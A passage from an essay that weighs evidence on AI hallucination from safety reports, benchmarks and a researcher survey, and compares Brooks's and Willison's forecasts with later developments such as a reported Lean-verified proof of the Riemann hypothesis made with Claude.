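More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February 2026. It lists invented information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems. The experts concluded that existing methods reduce such failures, but not enough for many high-stakes uses. That still looks right ten months later, since even a 5% error rate is far too high for unchecked drug doses.

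The same report also cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken users' critical thinking and encourage automation bias. "Early" is fair, since the month-long study of news judgments had no control group.

Stanford's annual AI Index has concentrated on how researchers measure hallucination. The 2025 edition noted that older tests of truthfulness, such as TruthfulQA, had not been widely adopted, and highlighted newer ones, including SimpleQA. This fits Kalai and colleagues' complaint that separate hallucination tests get little attention. The 2026 edition reported hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models on one benchmark. As with AA-Omniscience, these rates mean little unless the reader knows what they are percentages of.

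The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. It received 475 responses, mostly from academics. About 60% doubted that anyone would soon solve the problems of factuality and trustworthiness. On a separate question, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general AI.

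The first result is evidence that doubts about factuality weren't confined to a few well-known critics. But respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent the whole field. "Soon" also has no deadline, so the majority can't be shown to be wrong. "Solved" could mean anything from fewer errors than a careful person makes to none at all.

The AAAI report also shows how quickly figures go out of date. It states that, as of December 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the SimpleQA questions correctly. That figure was already old when the report came out, because OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 in late February 2025 and reported a score of 62.5%. The higher score does little to weaken the report's concern, since GPT-4.5 still missed more than a third of the questions.

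### Forecasts of stalled progress

Some reviewers noted that errors persisted and also suggested that progress was running out. Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022. Brooks ended his January 2024 scorecard by warning that another AI winter, a period when interest and funding collapse, might be "just around the corner". A year later, he thought making models larger would probably not make them much more trustworthy.

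The opposite happened. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) counts three major jumps in the abilities of models and coding agents in the year to November 2026. The table compares some of the more specific forecasts with what followed.

| Forecast | Made in | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| An AI winter may be near (Brooks) | January 2024 | No winter by December 2026 |
| AI is not about to eliminate coding as a job (Brooks) | January 2025 | The job survives, but by January 2026 Willison wrote less than a tenth of his code by hand |
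| AI is not about to replace scientists (Brooks) | January 2025 | Scientists remain, but AI has produced major results in mathematics |
| It will become "undeniable" that models write good code (Willison) | January 2026 | His later reviews agree, though "undeniable" is hard to test |

Brooks can fairly claim he was right that tasks would change but jobs would remain. He also hedged his warning about an AI winter with "may". But his scorecards would have badly misled a reader who used them to predict what AI would be able to do by late 2026.

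The clearest example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The AI did far more than the forecasts of a stall had suggested was likely, though it didn't replace the mathematician.

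This proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, so a persuasive but invalid argument fails. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People still had to confirm that the formal statement matched Riemann's conjecture, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

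With a checker like this, an unreliable model can produce a reliable result. If the model generates 999 invalid proofs and one valid one, the checker rejects the 999. In the formula for accepted falsehoods, the catch rate is practically 100%, so the model's error rate affects how much work it takes to find a proof but not whether the accepted proof is right.

The proof is therefore strong evidence against forecasts of stalled progress, but not against forecasts that hallucinations would persist. It also supports Brooks's view that the mechanism around a model matters, and Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with formal, rule-based systems. Willison's wish from 2023 has come true for mathematics, but not for most of what people ask chatbots. No equivalent of Lean can confirm a stranger's birthday or a summary of a court decision.

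### Who keeps the score

Brooks and Willison deserve credit for returning to their old predictions, which few commentators do. But they grade themselves, and the wording of a prediction can make a good grade easier to get. Brooks often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens.

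In January 2025, he also added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived before the date he predicted but aren't what people had promised, such as self-driving taxis that need remote human help. The distinction is reasonable, but it lets him decide whether an apparent failure of his own forecast counts.

Brooks sometimes rules against himself. In 2018, he predicted that conversational agents that carry long-term context and don't easily fall into repetitive patterns would be in use by 2025. In January 2026, he ruled that he had been too optimistic. By then ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, so another judge might have given him at least partial credit. But he was now asking for an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", a much higher standard than his original one, and judging by it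 made AI look less capable.

Anecdotes have a similar effect. Brooks's story about the Apple functions illustrates an invented answer well, but it comes from his first use of ChatGPT, and he told it in a review published in 2026. In the same passage, he acknowledged that newer, specialized coding assistants don't give programmers this kind of trouble. The *Encanto 2* example is memorable, but it's poor evidence of an error rate because reviewers have no reason to write about the many searches that returned a real film.
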